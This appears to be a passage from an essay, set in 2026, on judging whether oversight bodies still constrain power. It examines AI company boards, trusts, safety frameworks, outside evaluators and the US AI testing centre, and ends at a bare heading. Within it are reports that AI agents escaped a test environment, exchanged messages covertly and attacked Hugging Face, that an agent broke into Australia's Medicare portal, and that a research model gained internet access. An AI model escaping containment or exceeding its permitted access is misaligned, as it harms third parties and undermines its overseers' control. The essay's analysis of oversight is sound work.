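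Hanretty and Koop tried to deal with this problem by looking at individuals. Of their 321 chief executives, 26 had served for at least twelve years, and 18 of those worked at agencies where no chief had left soon after a change of government. They read about the other eight and found no sign of subservience. Sir Gordon Borrie, for instance, ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, many of them under Conservative governments, and then entered the House of Lords for Labour. A biography is weak evidence of what someone did in office, and their decisions are better evidence. But most oversight bodies have few long-serving members, so checking each one is feasible.

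An oversight body can hold meetings just for show. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability processes that nobody meaningfully enforces and that the powerful can exploit. They traced six AI systems that states use for policing, surveillance or war, in countries from the United States to China. They found that rules requiring a human to review a system's output had no effect when its users did not follow them. An audit that checked only whether such a rule existed would have missed this.

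When an oversight body still works, its meetings sometimes end with a different decision from the one on the draft agenda, members occasionally vote against the chair, and someone other than the supervised party puts items up for discussion. These signs are hard to fake for long. A run of unanimous votes is weaker evidence that a body has stopped working, since members may settle their differences beforehand. In April 1942 outsiders could see the Reichstag's vote but not who had drafted the text.

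Secrecy hides these signs, and outsiders may not be able to tell why information is missing. Some secrecy is legitimate, since inspectors handle trade secrets and security information. The monitor can still compare the present with the baseline. A body that has never published its refusals is less worrying than one that published them for five years and then stopped. The monitor can also ask for facts that reveal nothing sensitive, such as the date of the last meeting, the number of members present or the number of proposals the body has seen. If an overseer won't answer such questions, that is a weak sign that it no longer constrains anyone.

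A body can be independent and still fail. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent on paper and in practice, employed more than 2,500 people and had extensive powers. Critics blamed its light-touch approach for its failure to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Nobody had taken its powers away, so a monitor looking for signs that it had been weakened would have found few, and would have had to judge the quality of its decisions instead.

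## Checks on AI developers: boards, trusts, safety rules and outside evaluators

Most of the people who can stop a leading AI company get that power from the company's own charter or from an agreement with it. To judge whether they can still use it, an outsider has to find out who appoints the directors, who can rewrite the rules, and what happened the last time somebody said no to the company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the clearest case for comparison because its board fired the chief executive in 2023, the strongest step a board can take.

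### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Before 2025 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors did not answer to investors. Their duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

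More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after his removal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Nobody showed that the directors had exceeded their powers. A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns.

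The directors had the votes and the legal right to remove Altman, but they also needed the company to keep running under someone else, and the staff refused to go along. Papen kept his post after losing the vote of September 1932 because President Hindenburg stood by him. Altman had no such official behind him, only people who were free to leave. That freedom can also restrain a chief executive, so the reversal does not simply show a good check failing. The directors had told employees very little about their reasons, and many employees owned stakes they would soon be able to sell. But any later OpenAI board will know that the attempt failed, which may make it less willing to try again.

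### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26 per cent of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to object, and they obtained commitments in return for not doing so. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these:

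- **Directors.** The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It does this through a special class of shares, Class N.
- **Consent.** The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that vote on directors.
- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not what shareholders would earn.
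- **Halting a release.** The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards. It can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- **Resources.** The company must give the foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.
- **Notice.** The foundation must tell the attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights.

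OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the other party's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. That makes the memorandum more binding than the company's promises. But the attorney general gets notice of changes without the power to veto them, and the foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, so the arrangement depends on that board.

Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise, so they are supposed to question plans they have approved themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." This is a milder form of the merger of offices in August 1934, since the overlap is partial and does not include the courts or attorneys general.

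Both states required the two boards to have slightly different members. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to be off the company's board within a year. The chair, Zico Kolter, already was. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, as the second such director. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

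Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who had opposed the restructuring, checked OpenAI against 20 of its commitments that September, shortly before Christiano's appointment became public. They rated five as kept and could only presume that another eight were, because nothing about those eight was public. They rated three as potentially broken and one as partly kept, and left three open. The critics have an interest in finding fault, but they gave OpenAI credit where they could. The count also reflects secrecy, since outsiders could confirm only a quarter of the commitments nearly a year after the two states had secured them.

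### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The safety committee can intervene. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

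There is some evidence that the committee has used its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that he had met no pushback. Two requests for delay that the company followed are better evidence of the committee's power than any clause in a charter. It would also help to know which models they concerned, what the committee objected to and whether the models changed before release, but OpenAI has not published this.

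The committee consists of part-time directors, and the critics found no sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than the critics think, but "grantmaking organization" is still an odd description of a body with the power to halt a release.

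Then came an incident in which no release was involved. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. The critics assembled the dates from OpenAI's own disclosures and from press reports:

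| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents begin to communicate on an improvised message board |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to an evaluation, but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI, having patched the server, resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, before OpenAI has realised that its own models were responsible |

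Each of these was a safety decision, and the memorandum gives the committee an approval right over company actions relating to safety in development as well as deployment. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. But a committee that reviews decisions mainly when a product is ready to launch will miss much of what now matters, because models can do harm while a company is still testing them. The committee's power to halt a release has not shrunk since 2025, but more of the dangerous decisions now happen before the point where it would be used.

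### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also a public benefit corporation, but it has an unusual feature, a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees, set up so that they have no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company, as Anthropic (2026) explained when the trustees chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court.

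The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect four of the seven directors. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven founders also gained a special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, the founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other three directors.

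According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Trust picks most of the board while the founders decide nearly everything that shareholders vote on, so adding the two powers together would misdescribe the structure. New share sales cannot dilute the founders' majority while their share exists. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote that share, its votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders.

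The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Insulating the founders is a reasonable aim for a company that expects to give up profit for safety. The extra votes also mean that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which may opt out of the exchange's rule that most directors be independent.

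In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees four of the board's seven seats, and Anthropic announced that they now made up a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust's influence, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it really elected a majority. In May one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. With three directors on each side, the chief executive breaks a tie. For at least four months, the Trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, although the Trust had kept all its powers and could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

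The vacancy has innocent explanations. Finding a director takes time, and Kreps probably left because of a conflict of interest. A monitor should still record the vacancy and the date it ends.

The Trust can only choose and remove directors and give advice. According to Popular AI, Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Before the listing, the company also had to notify them in advance of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It is less clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave that decision to the board. OpenAI's committee has a narrower remit than the Trust but more direct power, because it can stop a particular product.

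Opinions differ about the trustees. Anthropic presented the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, as adding to a body that works to hold the company to its mission. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer on AI, describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Frazier called the arrangement a gamble on the character of five people, and noted that the founders had helped to choose the first trustees. None of this shows that the trustees are compliant, but the public record contains no case in which they and the company disagreed.

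### Who can overrule the trustees

A trust is a weaker check if shareholders can dissolve it over the trustees' objections. Anthropic has been open since 2023 that its shareholders have some power of this kind. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by John Morley and other lawyers who had worked on the design, called the power a failsafe against the trustees that a supermajority of stockholders could use. Anthropic explained that the structure was an experiment and might need correcting early on, so the required majorities would start lower and rise as the Trust's power grew.

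Critics asked how large those majorities were. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that without the figures nobody could tell whether the trustees had real power. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described a trust with enormous influence and undisclosed rules. The public certificate of incorporation did not settle the matter. As loops found, converting the Trust's shares into ordinary ones required the trustees' consent, so any way round them had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

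The prospectus came out four days after that article. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees agree. Employees have their own class of shares, which carry votes on only a few matters, including certain protections in the structure. Stokel-Walker, who also read the terms, stresses that any change would be hard because several groups have to consent.

Outside investors cannot remove the powers of Anthropic's trustees by themselves, because the founders can outvote them. The new structure therefore protects the Trust from the people most likely to want higher profits. But the Trust is also meant to restrain the company's leaders, who now share the power to remove it with the employees. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same in a similar dispute, or they might refuse, since many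 of them joined because of the company's stated concern for safety.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the founders' control before the listing. Companies often settle such questions before they go public, so the timing alone is weak evidence of anything. A later amendment to the Trust, made shortly before a decision the trustees were likely to oppose, would be much stronger evidence.

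### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, but never published the names of its members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had sought a more independent legal structure for years and that Google had turned it down. Google DeepMind is now a division of Alphabet, a public company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The laboratory's safety councils consist of Google's own staff.

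Apart from the ethics board, about which too little is known to judge, DeepMind has never had an outside body that could refuse its parent company anything. Its councils, like the Reichsrat, have been weak by design, so it would be wrong to call these checks hollowed out. A monitor can only note that they had no earlier strength to lose.

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, did have something to lose. It began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed it had dropped that status by 9 May 2024, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. The loss was modest, because such a status rarely allows anyone except shareholders to sue. What is striking is the delay. The change was on file, and it took the press more than a year to report it. In February 2026 SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI, so the same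 person now heads the company and its owner.

### Safety rules that a company can rewrite

Each of these companies has written and published rules for itself, usually a list of dangerous capabilities and what it will do if a model acquires them. The company also decides whether a model has acquired one, and it can change the rules. They aren't checks, because they give nobody else any power. They come closer to being checks when a court, a regulator or at least the public can compare the company's conduct with a fixed text.

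The best-known example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which the company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it removed the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. That November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company," partly because of this decision.

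Kaplan's argument has some force, because a pause by one company may hand the lead to a less careful one. However, that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By the time the policy changed, Anthropic could lose more by keeping it. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved amendments after consulting the Trust, so the trustees could comment on changes but not block them. The Trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April, about two months after the change.

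OpenAI's critics describe a different method, in which the old rules stay in place and weaker ones appear beside them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, known as SB 53, and with European rules. A company that breaks the framework it has published for SB 53 can face penalties. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework:

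| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches the "critical" level | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges risks and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group | No such assignment |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely not covered |

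OpenAI's legally enforceable promises are therefore narrower than its voluntary ones. OpenAI has not withdrawn the older Preparedness Framework, and a company may sensibly keep a legal filing short. But someone who read only the Framework would overestimate what OpenAI is legally required to do.

The Preparedness Framework also had gaps when OpenAI first needed its strictest part. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and to specify safeguards for the critical level before any model reached that level. By September 2026 the text was 17 months old and did not mention the foundation's power to stop a release. OpenAI had by then decided that a new model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. The company had announced in August that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime, but critics object that the safeguards came after the danger they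 were meant to address.

A dispute over an earlier model shows why the wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the wording was ambiguous. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low floor because a company may adopt whatever plan it likes and change it, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. The law would constrain companies even less if they could also decide afterwards what an unclear sentence meant.

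OpenAI's Charter contains a more drastic promise. If another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The company still publishes the Charter, as the memorandum requires, but has given little indication of how it would carry out the promise. Outsiders could not tell whether the company still meant it until that situation arose.

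### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did stop some work in 2026, and neither did so because an outside body had the power to order it.

After the Hugging Face attack and its own preliminary finding about Astra, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning, the training of models by trial and reward, for two weeks. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. From 20 September to 1 October it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

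Anthropic took a step of this kind on 30 November. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

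Nine months after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic thus delayed its work. Anyone who judged the company only by its rules would have guessed wrong, just as Cukierman and colleagues would have if they had judged central banks only by their statutes. But without the promise, outsiders could not hold Anthropic to a pause of any particular length, and its management could have ended the delay the next day without breaking a rule. The effect may also have been small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

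OpenAI's pauses look more like responses to a rule, because the Preparedness Framework calls for stopping development at the critical level. But the company decided what to stop, for how long and when it was safe to resume. The public record does not show whether the safety committee approved the restart, and that is the most useful question to ask about both pauses. The committee was a check if the company had to wait for its consent, but not if it only heard about the restart afterwards.

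### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In October and November 2026, both companies let outsiders work inside them. The arrangements differ most in how many organisations take part and how much the company can influence what they publish.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have narrower rights to publish.

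OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's terms at Anthropic appear to give it better access, but OpenAI uses four organisations with different methods, which are harder to mislead than one. The rules on redaction matter more than either difference, because "confidential" could cover almost anything inside an AI company. A monitor should check whether evaluators mark where text is missing and whether they ever complain about a cut. A company's right to ask for a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, but evaluators who hope to be invited back may find it hard to refuse.

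Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The two have similar access, but bank examiners have a legal mandate and the bank cannot remove them, while METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

Evaluators, like the Reichstag's committees of inquiry, can produce public evidence but depend on others to act on it. That evidence can still be valuable. On 26 August, the day OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own brief investigation of how the agents had behaved, so readers could compare the two.

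### Signs at each body

The entries below describe the position in early December 2026, except where they give an earlier date.

| Body | Warning signs | Reassuring evidence | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Most directors also sit on the company's board, and two who joined in 2026 run companies that are large customers | It met the deadline for a second independent seat | Whether it has ever refused the company its consent |
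| OpenAI's safety committee | No known staff of its own (September 2026) | Two formal delays, which the company accepted | Which models it delayed, and whether it knew of the incidents before July |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | One of its four board seats was empty from May to at least October, and the founders gained new votes | It chooses most of the board, and trustees have no financial stake | Whether trustees and management have ever disagreed |
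| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Members work for the company they review | None that the public can check | Almost everything they decide |
| xAI | It dropped its public-benefit status without announcing it | None that the public can check | Whether anyone there can refuse Musk |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies invite them and may redact their reports | METR and Redwood Research published on the July attack | What the companies removed, and whether they can end the access early |

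## Checks held by governments: testing institutes, regulators and executive offices

Evaluators work inside OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies invited them. A government can make an overseer less dependent on companies by giving it a legal right to examine models, the power to fine their makers and a budget that no company controls, but it can also take these away. Governments promote the AI industry and buy from it, so they have reasons to keep an overseer quiet.

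### The American testing centre

The US government's office for testing advanced AI, which has had three names, began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The institute also set up a task force on security risks, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes. Its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and other agencies.

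In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, it stayed inside NIST, kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and still relied on voluntary agreements. Lutnick also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

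The centre has never had the legal power to block a release, and companies may decline its tests. Like the companies' outside evaluators, it can only produce evidence for others to act on. It therefore had two things to lose, its access to models and its freedom to publish.

Early May 2026 makes a good baseline. By then the centre had published research on security flaws in Chinese models, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the centre's powers to publish and test had little legal protection. Lutnick had rewritten its remit by announcement, without a vote in Congress, and a later secretary could do the same.

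### Three heads between April and July

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's post in April 2026 after four days. A Commerce official told the Daily Signal that the department had decided to go in another direction. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly out of dislike of Anthropic.

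After Burns's removal, later candidates could see that they might lose the job over a link with the wrong company. He was not being punished for a finding, because he had no time to publish one that might have angered anyone.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press published the fullest account of the centre's condition, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

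Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been the centre's acting head since July. He therefore both runs the centre and supervises it, so there is no separate head who might disagree with the director.

The testing centre changed heads twice in about three months, a rate far above the danger level that Cukierman and colleagues set for central banks. This doesn't show that anyone wanted a compliant director, since an administration that did could have appointed one by November. The long vacancy looks more like neglect, which can weaken a small office just as much.

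### The reports stop

In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Commerce had already removed, without explanation, the section of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

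The first recorded question from Congress came from Ted Budd, a senator from Trump's own party. On 30 June he wrote about the pause to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Both work in the White House, so Budd presumably thought the decision was made there and not by Lutnick. In the letter, he praises the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones (*CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 2026).

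Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, followed with a letter on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the departures of both directors, the missing web pages and the block on reports. He also pointed out that the administration itself had told the centre, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. He treats Fall as another director whom the White House forced out, but the public evidence for that is much weaker than for Burns.

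Publication did not stop completely. In July the centre and the UK AI Security Institute issued a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Working with a partner that publishes may make it harder for the centre to stay silent, but this is one example, and it concerned a foreign model, which is a weaker test of the centre's freedom than a model from an American company.

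The pause may have happened because the government was moving its tests into a classified process, and some findings about hacking or weapons should stay secret. But the centre could still publish how many models it has tested, and when, without revealing its methods.

### New routes around the centre, or a route to the top

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the order he signed on 2 June 2026 brought back a review before release, but made it voluntary.

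The June order gave the design of the classified tests to three other agencies: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that CISA was poorly equipped for the work because it had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had not had a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office.

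Decisions that the centre might have informed were thus moving elsewhere, which is one sign that a body is losing influence. But Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reported in July that the White House had raised the centre's role and was using it to judge which models were a real jump in capability. The two accounts are compatible if officials wanted the centre's technical judgment but did not want it made public.

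The Associated Press story supports that reading. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the centre's findings could now be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others argued that being close to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money.

The optimists' view is plausible because the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and an office that small may need a powerful patron. If they are right, we would expect the centre to get more money and a permanent director. It had neither by November, but the arrangement was too new for this to be strong evidence against them.

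Even success would solve only part of the problem. A direct line to the White House helps the president learn what a model can do, but Congress and the public learn less if the White House also decides which findings to release. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders also cannot look up what the office may ask for or whether it may change a conclusion.

The last step of the procedure is to trace the centre's latest refusal, but none is on record. The closest case to a federal refusal involves a model that Anthropic had limited to selected partners because of its capabilities. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, writes that Anthropic widened access in July only after the federal government signed off. If so, someone in the government held a working check. No published rule specifies who that was or what would have followed a refusal.

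| Power of the centre | Early May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Working, with three new agreements | Unclear: the description of the agreements has gone, and other agencies design the classified tests |
| Publishing findings | Working | Weakened: one known joint report since the pause |
| Advising the president | Through the Commerce Department | Perhaps stronger, through an informal line |
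| Stopping a release | Never had it | Never had it |

### Who can dismiss an American regulator

A stronger agency with a legal mandate may not be a remedy, because the president could still control it. A 1935 Supreme Court decision had allowed Congress to protect members of independent commissions by limiting the grounds on which a president could dismiss them. In June 2026 the Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud. According to Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, the result is that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, the central bank, now answers to the White House.

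He applies this to the proposals for an AI regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause in development until a new cabinet agency exists. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wants an office that can block a model's release, and the Treasury wants an industry body that reports to one of its officials. Under each plan, the president could fire the person in charge. Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

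The ruling makes American statutes a less reliable guide to an agency's independence. The law that created the FTC still lists the grounds for dismissing a commissioner, and an index like the one Cukierman and colleagues built would give the agency points for that clause. A monitor has to know the case law to see that the clause no longer binds the president.

On 24 April, before the Court had ruled, Trump also reportedly fired the whole National Science Board, which is required by statute and sets policy for the government's main funder of basic research. Three days later, according to AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026), the board's website still listed the old members and a meeting on 5 May. Anyone who checked only for a statute, a membership list and a scheduled meeting would have missed the firings.

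The president's side has a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and an unelected agency can serve its own interests or the industry's. This argument works best when the agency regulates private companies. It works badly when the agency is supposed to check the government's own use of AI, for example by the police or the army, because the overseer then depends on the person being overseen. A Weimar minister asked to countersign the president's order was in a similar position.

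The ruling does not apply to the states. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and the president cannot dismiss the state officials who enforce these requirements.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The document consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to have four layers of control:

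- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that checks the same thing.
- **An independent committee of the company's board** that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The reports therefore go only to the company's own directors. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, writes that no public authority receives them or can impose sanctions. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements.

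A recent incident shows why a public recipient matters. In August OpenAI learned that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, it told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A company could keep every promise in the accord and still report an incident this way.

Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and compared it to "a constitution". The comparison overstates the accord, because a constitution normally gives somebody the power to act when another person breaks it. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, mentioned consequences for a company that broke the agreement but did not specify them. Trump said that the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans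 to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Both can already investigate crimes, but failing to appoint an auditor is not a crime.

The accord still has some value. Six companies have signed a short list of things outsiders can ask about, beginning with the names of the auditor and the committee members. It leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it while calling it only a start. The FTC has long treated a company's broken public promise as deception, so it might be able to enforce parts of the accord if it chose to.

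It is hard to predict whether the FTC would want to act. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), an opinion article, reconstructs the sequence of events. Some weeks before the signing, Trump warned AI companies that they could face the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they slowed development, and the FTC quietly opened an inquiry into possible harms to consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing and announced the inquiry the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed him to the new Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relations with the companies Ferguson was investigating.

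The accord also commits the companies to regular meetings on safety standards. The companies had said that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, was the main obstacle to such cooperation. Austin reads the clause as an informal waiver that the administration could withdraw from any company if it disliked how that company cooperated with the others, especially if they agreed to slow down.

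Nobody has shown that the administration used the inquiry in this way, and the inquiry was not punishment for breaking the accord, because the FTC opened it before anyone signed. Even so, the companies have to guess which kinds of caution the government will tolerate. Although the accord gives no outsider power over them, officials have a good deal of power over them by other means, and there is no published rule for how they use it.

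### The Super Intelligence Force and Jay Clayton's three jobs

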